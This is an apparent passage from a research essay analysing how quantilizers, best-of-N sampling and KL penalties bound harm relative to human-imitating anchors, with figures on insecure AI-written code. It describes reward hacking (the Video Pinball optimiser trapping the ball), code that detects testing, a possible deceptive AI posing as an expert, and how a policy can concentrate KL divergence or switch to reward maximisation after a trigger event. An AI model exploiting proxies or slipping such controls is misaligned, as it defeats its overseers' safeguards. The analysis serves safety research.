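Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the functions that run a system command receive fixed text and the other half receive text from users. Programmers build the command by joining strings in 40% of the functions with fixed text, where this is harmless, and in 2% of those with user text, where an attacker can exploit it. So 1% of all their functions are exploitable. A model trained on this code without information about where the text comes from would join strings at the programmers' overall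 rate of 21% in both kinds of function, which would make 10.5% of its functions exploitable. A scanner that flags every joined string would report 21% for both the programmers and the model.

The comparison of human and machine code by Improta and colleagues gave models this kind of partial information. The models saw the description and signature of each function but not the project around it. Semgrep flagged these shares of what they wrote:

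| Language | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and the newer gpt-oss-20B for C. Human versions of the same functions had rates of 5.6%, 3.0% and 8.9%, so the models' rates ranged from three quarters of the human rate to six and a half times the human rate.

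Qwen's 6.7% rate in C is low partly because about 16% of its C outputs were empty or impossible to parse, and a scanner finds nothing in an empty function. Among its usable functions, the rate could be as high as 8.0%. The models' functions were also at most about half as long as the human ones. In C, OpenAI's model had 17% fewer findings than the humans in total but about 50% more per line of code.

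Counts of particular weaknesses differ far more than the totals, so an overall rate close to the human one can hide a large increase in one dangerous kind of flaw. Semgrep reported path traversal 14 times in the human Java functions and 4 times in Qwen's, but 2,886 times in GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 3,738 times in DeepSeek-Coder's. Missing context may explain part of this, since real projects often have a helper function that checks file paths, and a model without access to that function has to write everything itself. In Python, the same two models had far fewer missing checks for unusual conditions than the humans, but five to six times as many command injections.

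Developers trained these models further to follow instructions, so they are not pure imitators. The gap between their code and human code combines the effects of that training, missing context and imperfect imitation, and the study can't separate these effects. The models' training data is also undisclosed and may well be worse than the human sample.

Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model that Anthropic released in May 2026, still had a higher rate of flagged code than the humans. Improta and colleagues gave it the 600 sampled tasks from their benchmark of issue-prone functions, and Semgrep flagged 30.2% of its functions and 22.7% of the human versions. Most of the difference came from Python, where the rates were 28.0% for Claude and 15.5% for the humans. Code length can't explain the Python difference, because Claude's functions were almost exactly as long as the human ones.

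### Errors that add up over a long task

All of these tests scored single outputs. In a long task, an imitator's small errors can lead it into situations the demonstrators never encountered, where it has no examples to copy. For example, careful drivers correct a slight drift at once, so recordings of their driving contain few cars halfway out of their lane. An imitator trained on those recordings learns little about how to get back.

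Suppose an imitator makes such an error with probability 0.1% at each step. If it always recovered immediately, it would spend an average of 0.1 steps out of 100 in unfamiliar situations. If it never recovered, it would spend about 5, because an error at step 20, for example, would also leave it in unfamiliar situations for the remaining 80 steps. Without recovery, the average over T steps with error probability ε is roughly εT²/2 as long as errors remain unlikely, so doubling the length of the task quadruples it.

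How much the error grows depends on the type of action. According to the review in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the problem is milder for discrete choices such as words, where a different training loss may be enough to stop the error from growing with the length of the task. For continuous actions, such as steering angles and the movements of a robot arm, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long. This worst-case result shows that such tasks exist, but it doesn't establish whether a particular task, such as driving on a motorway, is one of them.

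Discrete actions do not guarantee safety, however. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the security of AI-written code, reports that repeatedly refining a program can add critical vulnerabilities. Coding agents often revise their own work, so a harm rate measured on first drafts may understate the rate in the finished program.

### Which rate to use in a guarantee

A quantilizer or a KL penalty keeps a system close to a trained model rather than to the people whose behaviour the model learned from. A guarantee based on the anchor's harm rate therefore has to use the model's rate. The path-traversal figures show that the rate in the data is only a rough guide to the model's rate.

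Developers should measure the model's rate separately for each kind of prompt the system will get in use. If strangers can send prompts, an attacker can choose the kind with the highest rate, so a guarantee that covers attackers has to use that rate. For the image generator trained on the original collection, it is at least 22.8%, not 0.9%. Developers also need to sample outputs the way the deployed system will, since a model with greedy decoding is in effect a different anchor. If the guarantee covers whole episodes, they have to run the model through whole episodes.

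Harm is in one respect easier to measure in a model than in people, because developers can generate as many functions or web pages as they can check. Recording ten human crashes would take hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. Very low rates are still hard to establish in a model. If 10,000 outputs for one kind of prompt contain no harm, the true rate could be as high as 0.03% at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also doesn't apply to kinds of prompts that nobody tested, and an imitator's behaviour in unprecedented situations is a particular problem for KL penalties.

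The human rate remains useful for harms that only become visible later, because a function a model has just written has no history of attacks and fixes. Developers could estimate the model's rate of actual harm by multiplying the human rate of actual harm by the ratio of the model's flagged rate to the human flagged rate. For Java, that ratio would be between 2 and 6.5. This method assumes that a flag is equally likely to mark a real flaw in both kinds of code. In the invented example with the joined strings, the ratio would be 1, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of ten.

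## How much can a quantilizer multiply the harm in its anchor?

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of its anchor can multiply the anchor's harm rate by at most 1/q. The actual multiplier depends on how the proxy reward scores harmful actions. If they score the same as harmless ones, the harm rate doesn't change. If they all score in the top 10%, a quantilizer with q = 10% raises a harm rate of 5.6% to 56%.

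### Deriving the bound

Jessica Taylor defined the quantilizer in a 2016 paper, and Carey restates her definition. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the anchor. Rank all actions by proxy reward and go down the list from the best, adding up their probabilities, until the sum reaches q. The quantilizer gives every action above this cut-off the probability

Q(a) = D(a) / q

and every action below it a probability of zero. The action at the cut-off often belongs only partly to the top fraction, so it gets whatever probability is left over.

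No action's probability can therefore exceed D(a)/q. Actions above the cut-off have a probability of exactly D(a)/q, and those below it have a probability of zero. The cut-off action gets the leftover probability, which is also at most D(a)/q because this action and those above it make up at least q of the anchor. If all harmful actions have a total probability of p under the anchor, adding up these limits shows that they have at most p/q under the quantilizer. The same argument works for expected cost, provided that no action has a negative cost.

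This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, and it works best for very rare harms. Suppose programmers write code that detects when it is being tested one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 1% would write such code at most one time in 10,000, while a system that maximised the test score might write it every time.

The way a quantilizer handles ties can affect how much it multiplies harm. Suppose 40% of the drafts for a task pass every test and so tie for the top score, and q is 10%. Taylor and Carey order tied actions arbitrarily, so an unlucky ordering could put all the harmful drafts into the chosen tenth. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) avoids this by defining quantilizers so that tied actions share probability in proportion to the anchor. The quantilizer then returns a random passing draft, and no draft becomes more than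 2.5 times as likely as it was under the anchor.

### When the proxy favours harm

The cap describes the worst case. By Bayes' rule, the exact figure is

quantilizer's harm rate = p × P(in the top q | harmful) / q,

where P(in the top q | harmful) is the share of the anchor's harmful actions that fall in the top fraction. If harm is independent of the proxy, that share is q, and the harm rate stays at p. If the proxy favours harmful actions, the share is higher than q. It can reach 100%, which gives the cap of p/q, unless p is larger than q and the harmful actions don't all fit. If the proxy disfavours harmful actions, the quantilizer does less harm than its anchor.

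All of these can happen with one coding assistant. If the tests never include malicious input, a function that doesn't check its input passes as often as one that does, so quantilizing on the test score leaves that flaw as common as before. If the score also rewards speed, leaving out the check raises the score, and the flaw becomes more common. A memory error that crashes the program during testing becomes rarer. In driving, a proxy that rewards progress along the route probably favours speeding.

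Developers can estimate the share in the formula by running the proxy on examples of a known harm. If 30% of the vulnerable programs that people write for some request score in the top tenth, quantilizing at q = 10% triples the rate of vulnerable programs. The estimate requires a representative sample of the harm, so it doesn't work for harms that nobody has thought of.

A proxy can look reliable on ordinary outputs and still favour the rare bad one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two of them have a probability of 49% each, with an acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of only 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest proxy score (0.64, against 0.62 and 0.48). Across the anchor, the correlation between proxy and acceptability is still 0.88. A quantilizer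 on this anchor would produce these results:

| q | Chance of the worst output | Average proxy score | Average acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (plain imitation) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| 2% or less | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Mild quantilization helps a good deal here, because it discards the mediocre output. But when the quantilizer samples only from the top 6% or so of outputs, or fewer, it does worse than the people it copies, even though its proxy score keeps rising. Demski and Garrabrant warn that tightening this setting seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

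### The cap at measured rates

This table applies the cap to three rates from the earlier sections:

| Harm rate in the human data | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6% (Python functions that Semgrep flags) | 11.2% | 56% | no limit |
| 0.4% (road users within two seconds of a collision, Argoverse 2) | 0.8% | 4% | 40% |
| 0.02% (files later replaced in a fix that cites a CVE) | 0.04% | 0.2% | 2% |

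Once q falls to p or below, the cap is 100% or more and gives no protection, because every action in the top fraction could be harmful. Demski and Garrabrant suggest starting from an acceptable level of risk and working backwards to q. Guaranteeing a harm rate of at most 1% requires q to be at least p/1%. For the close calls in the table, the quantilizer would have to choose from at least the best 40% of human driving. For the flagged functions, no q is large enough, since the rate is above 1% even with plain imitation.

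Lowering q also brings diminishing returns. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the average score is 0.8 standard deviations above the human mean in the top half, 1.8 in the top tenth, and 2.7 in the top hundredth. So going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds only 0.9 standard deviations to the average score.

The three rows use different units (functions, road users over 11 seconds, and files) and cover different kinds of harm, so they don't show that one anchor is safer than another. In the last row, 0.02% is a lower limit on the share of files that are vulnerable, so 0.2% is only a lower limit on the worst case at q = 0.1. That doesn't guarantee a cap on harm, which would require an upper limit on p.

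The harm rate also has to be measured in the same unit the quantilizer chooses. If the quantilizer picks whole files of ten functions, and each function has an independent 5.6% chance of being flagged, 44% of files contain at least one flagged function. Choosing from the top tenth gives no guarantee in this case, because every file in that tenth could contain a flagged function.

The cap must also use the harm rate for the specific type of request. For the issue-prone C tasks, where that rate was 40%, the cap is 80% at q = 0.5 and reaches 100% at q = 0.4, where it no longer limits anything. In a short forum comment, Carey describes language models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers of human text, with q equal to the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. If one text in a million begins with a certain prompt, q is one in a million, and the harm rate across all text gives no useful limit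 on harm in what follows.

### Best-of-N sampling

LessWrong's page on *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Best-of-N sampling, a similar method that is easy to build, draws N outputs from the anchor and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

*BOND* (2024) derives the exact probability of each output under best-of-N. It equals the output's probability under the anchor multiplied by a sum of N terms, each of which is at most 1, so no output becomes more than N times as likely. Without ties, the density ratio is

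N × F^(N − 1),

where F is the share of the anchor that scores lower than the output. With N = 10, the ratio is close to 10 at the very top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a ratio of 10 throughout the top tenth and zero below it. Best-of-10 is therefore less strict, and it returns something from outside the top tenth 35% of the time.

Its worst case follows from a derivation in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). If outputs are lined up from worst to best by proxy score, drawing from the anchor is like drawing a random number between 0 and 1. Best-of-N draws N such numbers and keeps the largest. If the harmful outputs occupy the top p of the line, the result is harmless only if all N numbers fall below 1 − p. So the harm rate is

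1 − (1 − p)^N.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) constructs a case where this happens despite a safety check. There are only two possible outputs, and the unsafe one is rare. A learned safety score wrongly passes the unsafe output, and a learned reward ranks it above the safe one, so the system returns it whenever it appears among the N samples.

| Harm rate in the human data | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
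| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6% | 10.9% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 33% |
| 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

These figures are slightly below the quantilizer's caps at q = 1/N, and the gap is largest where the caps are high. At q = p, a quantilizer could do harm every time, while best-of-N with N = 1/p does harm at most about 63% of the time if p is small. For rare harms and small N, the two limits are nearly the same.

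Drawing more samples can make the results worse even when the proxy is fairly good. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) considers prompts on which the model rarely produces an acceptable answer. On these prompts, most additional samples are bad answers that the proxy might wrongly rate highly, so the chance of accepting a bad answer grows with N, at least until N is large enough for good answers to appear.

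*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the weakness of best-of-N to reward models that are accurate only on typical outputs, and proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of atypical ones. This should help against strange exploits, but it seems much less promising against ordinary human flaws, because these can be typical outputs, such as an insecure file server that programmers have copied for 15 years.

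### Choosing whole plans or single steps

In a task with several steps, a quantilizer can choose a complete plan or choose each step separately. The difference matters most when harm comes from a combination of steps.

Suppose a coding agent is writing a program that handles user input. It decides whether the program checks the input when it arrives and whether it checks again before using it. Programmers skip each check 10% of the time, independently, and the program is exploitable only if both are missing, which happens in 1% of programs. Suppose the proxy rewards speed, so skipping a check always raises the score. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of whole programs skips both checks at most 10% of the time. One that picks from the top tenth at each step always skips both, so every program it writes is exploitable.

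Each of the two steps was ten times as likely as under the anchor, and the ratios multiply, so the combination was a hundred times as likely. Over T steps, the ratio for a whole sequence can reach (1/q)^T. With q = 0.5, it can reach about a million in twenty steps. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The ratios don't compound in this way if each harmful action does its damage on its own. In the earlier example of an agent with a harm rate of 0.1% per action, the expected number of harmful actions over 100 steps is 0.1. Quantilizing every step at q = 0.1 raises that to at most 1, and up to 63% of episodes then contain at least one harmful action. Quantilizing whole episodes isn't obviously safer here. If harm is independent across steps, up to 9.5% of the anchor's episodes contain a harmful action, so quantilizing at q = 0.1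 could raise the share to 95%. But the per-step calculation assumes that the anchor's harm rate stays at 0.1%, and an agent that always takes an action from the top tenth may soon be in situations that human programmers rarely face.

Choosing whole plans also takes more work, because the system has to generate and score about 1/q complete episodes for each one it carries out. It can't run a hundred versions of a real car journey and keep the best, so it would have to predict how the world responds, and the harm rate of the plan it chooses would depend on those predictions.

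### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

Taylor also proved that no strategy that keeps every density ratio at or below 1/q has a higher expected proxy reward than a quantilizer. This is because a quantilizer gives the highest-scoring action the full probability the limit allows, D(a)/q, then does the same for the next one, and so on until no probability is left.

The limit on the ratio is necessary if the designers know nothing about the harm except its average under the anchor. Suppose a strategy makes some action 20 times as likely as the anchor does. All of the harm might come from that action, which would make the strategy's expected harm 20 times the anchor's. If the strategy takes an action that people never take, the human data puts no limit on its expected harm.

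Carey's theorems show how much this result depends on what the proxy leaves out. He splits true performance into the explicit proxy reward and a hidden reward, which covers everything the designers care about but didn't write down. He calls demonstrations k-adequate if their average hidden reward is at least −k, so individual demonstrations can be terrible as long as the average is acceptable. In *When to use quantilization*, a forum post from 2019, he explains the intuition that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

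The best strategy then depends on how good or bad the hidden reward of a single action can be:

| Hidden reward of an action | Best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most c, but possibly very negative | Quantilizer | Its average proxy reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, but possibly very positive | Optimiser or imitator | Highest proxy reward − c, or the demonstrators' average − k |
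| Unlimited in both directions | Imitator | The demonstrators' average proxy reward − k |

The first row covers a simple harm rate. A harmful action has a hidden reward of −1 and a harmless action has a hidden reward of 0, so c = 0, k = p, and the expected loss is at most p/q.

If c is above zero, the average can hide a lot of harm. Suppose 99% of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 1, and the remaining 1% have a hidden loss of 99. The average is exactly zero, so the demonstrations look adequate. But if the proxy ranks the harmful 1% highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% loses 99 every time. Medicine might have this structure, since the same doctors' decisions save many patients and seriously injure a few. MIRI mentions a related weakness from Taylor's paper, that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

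When hidden benefits are unlimited, as in the second row, the designers can infer little about any particular action from a good average. One rare action with an enormous benefit could make up for losses everywhere else, and the quantilizer might discard that action. The quantilizer could then cause as much hidden loss as the optimiser while getting a lower proxy reward. In the third row, any change to the demonstrators' mix of actions can be disastrous, because it might make the beneficial actions rarer and the harmful ones more common.

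Carey considers the third row the realistic one for a fully general, autonomous system, whose actions could do enormous good or harm. For narrower tasks, he thinks quantilizing could be appropriate if doing slightly better than a human is enough, the proxy or the demonstrations contain everything important, the system doesn't make large unseen benefits rarer, and the best human actions score well enough to justify departing from imitation. He leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

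### Three games with human players

Carey tested the idea in three simulated games, each with a proxy reward that an optimiser could exploit:

| Game | Human games recorded | Proxy reward | What the optimiser did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley quickly) | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper (make a one-legged robot hop forward) | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
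| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

For Video Pinball, true performance was the score minus a penalty for time spent trapping the ball. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded games by proxy reward and used behavioural cloning on the top fraction q, with values of q between 0.5 and 0.01. He compared the results with a clone trained on all the games and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the proxy.

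The quantilizers had better true performance than the optimisers in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

In Video Pinball, even the proxy reward showed no clear trend as q fell, so the quantilizers apparently failed to learn what made the best games good. This should have been the easiest of the three cases, because it is the only one in which the theory offers a guarantee (its hidden reward is never above zero). Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only a sample of the anchor and only approximates its top fraction. At q = 0.01, the sample in Video Pinball is about four games (compared with about 38 in Hopper), which is very little to train a neural network on.

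The experiments are therefore decent evidence that staying close to human play prevents the crudest exploits, but weak evidence that quantilizing improves on copying people. They also don't test the cap, because Carey measured average performance rather than how often each system did something harmful compared with the human players.

### Is a quantilizer any safer than its anchor?

In practice, a quantilizer's anchor would be a generative model, such as a language model trained on human text. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn argues that quantilizing adds little to such a model. Quantilizing makes the model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful, because the gain comes from choosing outputs that are less likely under the trusted distribution. Each halving of q also doubles the number of samples needed and adds only one bit of selection, so 100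 samples give less than seven bits.

Jermyn imagines asking a model for the plan of a good and very capable biologist. Even with a single sample, the model might imitate someone who only thinks they are good. With many samples, the highest-scoring plan might come from imitating a biologist more capable than any living one, or a deceptive AI that pretends to be one. The cap still holds for these outputs, but it is a multiple of the rate at which the model produces them, and nobody can measure that rate in human data because the demonstrations contain no such biologists.

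One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimise without any anchor, not to make generative models safer, and that they suit cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection. The same commenter considers an unsafe training distribution a more important problem than the harm that selection adds. The measured rates partly support this, since the choice of q is a secondary concern when the anchor's output is insecure 40% of the time on some requests. If an anchor does something terrible once in a billion actions, multiplying that rate by 100 is easy to accept, and an optimiser without an anchor could be far worse.

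Another commenter suggests feeding a model's best outputs back into its training, so that its typical output gradually improves. Jermyn replies that this at least seems better than asking directly for a superhuman model, but he isn't very reassured, because gradual improvement could still end in a dangerous model. The cap on harm also rises tenfold with each round at q = 0.1, because the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth of the original anchor. Three rounds therefore allow up to a thousandfold increase in harm.

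The two sides also differ on what happens when a quantilizer builds or modifies other AI systems. Demski and Garrabrant note that it has no special reason to preserve its own design, so its successor might not be a quantilizer. MIRI answers that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the anchor. This again depends on how often such actions occur in the anchor. They may well be rare in everyday office work, but programmers routinely write code that trains optimisers.

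## How much harm does a KL penalty allow?

A KL penalty can let a rare harm become common. A quantilizer with q = 10% stays within 2.3 nats of its anchor and raises a harm rate of 0.1% to at most 1%. If developers only require a system to stay within 2.3 nats, the rate can reach 43%. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, so making one rare action hundreds of times as likely adds little to the divergence. The penalty also keeps the system close only to a model of people, which can differ widely from real people in unfamiliar situations.

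### The penalised objective and its solution

A developer who uses a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest value of

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy‖anchor).

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and the average in KL(policy‖anchor) runs over the policy's actions. The best policy has a simple form, which Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, calls classical:

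policy(a) = anchor(a) × exp(reward(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the anchor as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

An action that the anchor never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. This rarely helps with language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that they give almost every text some probability, even if it is astronomically small. Two actions with the same reward keep their relative frequency, so if harm is independent of the proxy reward, its rate doesn't change. But if harmful actions get one unit more reward than harmless ones, the odds of harm rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A harmful action that the anchor takes one time in a million then happens 2.2%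 of the time, and one that it takes 0.1% of the time happens 96% of the time.

### What a budget of D nats allows

Developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes. A target of D nats limits how common any harm can become in the policy's outputs.

To find the limit, sort all actions into harmful and harmless ones. The KL divergence is then the sum of three parts: one for the change in the total probability of harm, one for changes among the harmful actions, and one for changes among the harmless ones. (*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this split for correct and incorrect answers.) No part can be negative, so the first part alone must fit within the budget. If the harm rate is p under the anchor and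 p′ under the policy, then

p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) ≤ D.

A policy reaches the limit if it makes all harmful actions more likely by the same factor and all harmless ones less likely by the same factor. This table gives the highest possible harm rate for several budgets, next to the quantilizer's cap:

| Harm rate in the anchor | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 2.3 nats | 10 nats |
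| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6% (flagged Python functions) | 56% | 18% | 57% | 91% | no limit |
| 0.4% (close calls, Argoverse 2) | 4% | 5.7% | 29% | 54% | no limit |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.7% | 22% | 43% | no limit |
| 0.02% (files fixed for a CVE) | 0.2% | 2.6% | 17% | 35% | no limit |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 20% | 76% |

If the reference model does harm with probability p, a policy that does harm every time can have a KL divergence from it of as little as ln(1/p) nats. A KL limit of that size or more therefore doesn't restrict how often the policy does harm. For a one-in-a-million harm, ln(1/p) is 13.8 nats.

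The quantilizer should be compared with the 2.3-nat column, because a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can have a KL divergence from the anchor of at most ln(10) = 2.3 nats. The two limits are fairly close for common harms, but for rare harms the KL limit is thousands of times higher. Reducing the anchor's harm rate from 0.1% to one in a million lowers the quantilizer's limit by a factor of 1,000 but only halves the KL limit. Cleaner data therefore improves the worst case much less under a KL budget than under a quantilizer.

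A tighter budget would limit harm more, but it would also prevent most of the improvement developers want. Keeping a harm with a probability of 0.1% from rising above 1% requires a budget of 0.014 nats. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, raising the average by m standard deviations requires at least m²/2 nats, so 0.014 nats allows a gain of at most 0.17 standard deviations. The quantilizer gains 1.8 standard deviations with the same cap on harm. It uses 2.3 nats, though, and a KL budget of that size would allow a gain of 2.1.

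### What the size of the penalty allows

A fixed β gives a different limit if the reward is bounded. Z is an average of exp(reward/β) over the anchor's actions, so it can't be smaller than exp(lowest reward/β). No action can therefore become more than

exp(reward range/β)

times as likely as it was under the anchor. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give the same limit for rewards between zero and a maximum.

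For a reward between 0 and 1, matching the quantilizer's factor of 10 would take a β of about 0.43. *ARMOR* (2026) describes values of 0.1 or less as standard practice, which would allow a factor of 22,000 or more. (Reward scales vary between projects, so this comparison is rough.)

A fixed penalty can still be much safer than a fixed budget. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, moving away from the anchor raises the reward by at most 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.1 per nat, so moving more than 10 nats is always worse than staying at the anchor. If a harm has a one-in-a-million probability under the anchor, the fixed penalty limits its probability to 2.2%, but a budget of 10 nats allows 76%. A developer who wants the policy to use all 10 nats may have to keep lowering β until it does.

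If the reward has no upper bound, exp(reward range/β) gives no limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence close to zero, provided the reward is heavy-tailed under the anchor, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare. Suppose the anchor's actions score above t with probability 1/t². A policy that raises the probability of scoring above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score, with a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Adding 10 through scores above a million requires a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the probability of scoring above t were exp(−t) instead, the divergence needed to add 10 this way would approach 10 nats as t grew.

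The policy in this example still behaves like the anchor 99% of the time, so Kwa and colleagues describe the typical result as a system no more useful than its anchor despite a huge proxy reward. But if the extreme scores come from a catastrophic exploit, making that exploit 10,000 times as common is much worse than making no progress.

They tested two reward models for language and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, and using the best one 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of 13.4 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. So this failure is probably not a pressing problem for reward models of that kind, and a bounded reward rules it out. Light tails don't guarantee good results, however, because the theorem that would guarantee them assumes that the proxy's errors are independent of true quality, which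 the researchers think is often false.

Both limits also assume that the anchor stays the same. In Zhang's method, the anchor is a recent version of the model in training, and *ARMOR* resets it to the best version so far. If each round reached its exact solution with the same reward, the factors would multiply, and k rounds with coefficient β would have the same effect as one round with β/k. Ten rounds with β = 1 would allow a factor of 22,000, though each round alone allows a factor of 2.7. Developers can infer little about such a system from a harm rate measured in human data unless they add up the divergence from the original anchor.

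### Budgets per token and per episode

The divergence over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so a small divergence per token can become large over an episode. At 0.04 nats per token, the divergence over a 256-token text is about 10 nats.

In the earlier example, the anchor has a harm rate of 0.1% per action and episodes last 100 actions, so 9.5% of episodes contain at least one harmful action. If the agent may diverge from the anchor by 0.1 nats at every action, its harm rate can rise to 3.7% per action, and 98% of episodes then contain at least one harmful action. If the limit is 0.1 nats for the whole episode, at most 25% of episodes can contain one.

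A limit on the average KL divergence per token is weaker still, because the policy can concentrate all of its divergence in one place. Suppose that a program becomes exploitable through a single choice that programmers make one time in a million. A policy allowed 10 nats for the whole program can make that choice 76% of the time and write everything else normally. If the program is 256 tokens long, the average is only 0.04 nats per token.

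The effects of small changes in behaviour can also accumulate. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a system to dose insulin for simulated patients with diabetes, using a proxy reward that emphasised the cost of insulin. At each step, one policy was only slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin, but over time its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

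### Why the order of the two distributions matters

Suppose an anchor does harm 5% of the time, and developers want a policy that never does harm but otherwise behaves the same. KL(policy‖anchor) is then −ln(0.95), or about 0.05 nats. KL(anchor‖policy) is infinite, because the anchor sometimes does harm and the policy never does. If KL(anchor‖policy) were limited to 0.05 nats, the policy could only lower the harm rate to about 0.8%.

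The usual order, KL(policy‖anchor), is also much better at preventing new harm than the reverse, KL(anchor‖policy). *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives the exact solution for both orders when the reward is either 0 or 1. Suppose the reward is 1 only for an exploit that the anchor uses one time in a million, and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1. The optimal policy uses the exploit 2.2% of the time under the usual penalty and 90% of the time under the reverse.

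The literature calls KL(policy‖anchor) "reverse KL" and KL(anchor‖policy) "forward KL". Developers sometimes have good reasons to choose forward KL, which penalises a policy for losing abilities that the anchor has. The same paper trained small language models on mathematics and then on chat. On a scale where 100 means no loss in mathematics and 0 means as much loss as with no penalty, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 73 with forward KL and 26 with reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, reports better results with reverse KL when models are being trained on mathematics. Neither experiment measured harm, but forward KL preserves the anchor's bad habits along with its skills.

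Developers can also end up with the wrong order by accident. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that several ways of coding the penalty don't train the model as intended. One popular estimate in effect penalises the divergence in the opposite order.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

All these limits depend on the harm rate of the anchor, which is a model trained to imitate a person. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can be infinitely far from the person in KL divergence even when the policy is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to the person.

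Developers train an imitator to give high probability to what people did, which makes KL(person‖imitator) small. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that this divergence shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But a limit on harm requires KL(policy‖person) to be small, and the paper doesn't prove that it is.

The paper's simplest imitator estimates the probability of an action in a given situation by counting how often the human expert took it, adding one, and dividing by the number of visits to the situation plus the number of possible actions. Suppose the expert has two options, never chooses the harmful one, and has faced the situation 998 times. The imitator then gives the harmful option a probability of 1/1,000. The imitator is very accurate here, only 0.001 nats from the expert. But a policy that may move 2.3 nats from the imitator can choose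 the harmful option 43% of the time.

In a situation that nobody has faced before, the same imitator gives each of the two options a probability of 50%. A system that always chooses the harmful one then has a KL divergence of only 0.7 nats from the imitator.

### The theorem on unprecedented situations

A better imitator would generalise from similar situations instead of treating each new one as wholly unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator has a version of this problem. Their imitator is based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. It discards the programs that the data contradict. Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, so shorter programs count for more.

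We can modify any program that predicts people's behaviour well by adding the instruction "if event E happens, switch to maximising the reward". Until E happens, the original and modified programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data favours one over the other. The modified program is less likely only because it is longer. If the addition takes Δ bits, the imitator must give the switch a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ).

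Once E happens, a policy can therefore switch to near-maximal reward while adding a total of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, to the KL divergence. The extra instruction has to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, and include a fixed amount of code for the search. If all this took 30 bits (an invented figure), the switch would add 21 nats. This total doesn't grow with the number of actions that follow.

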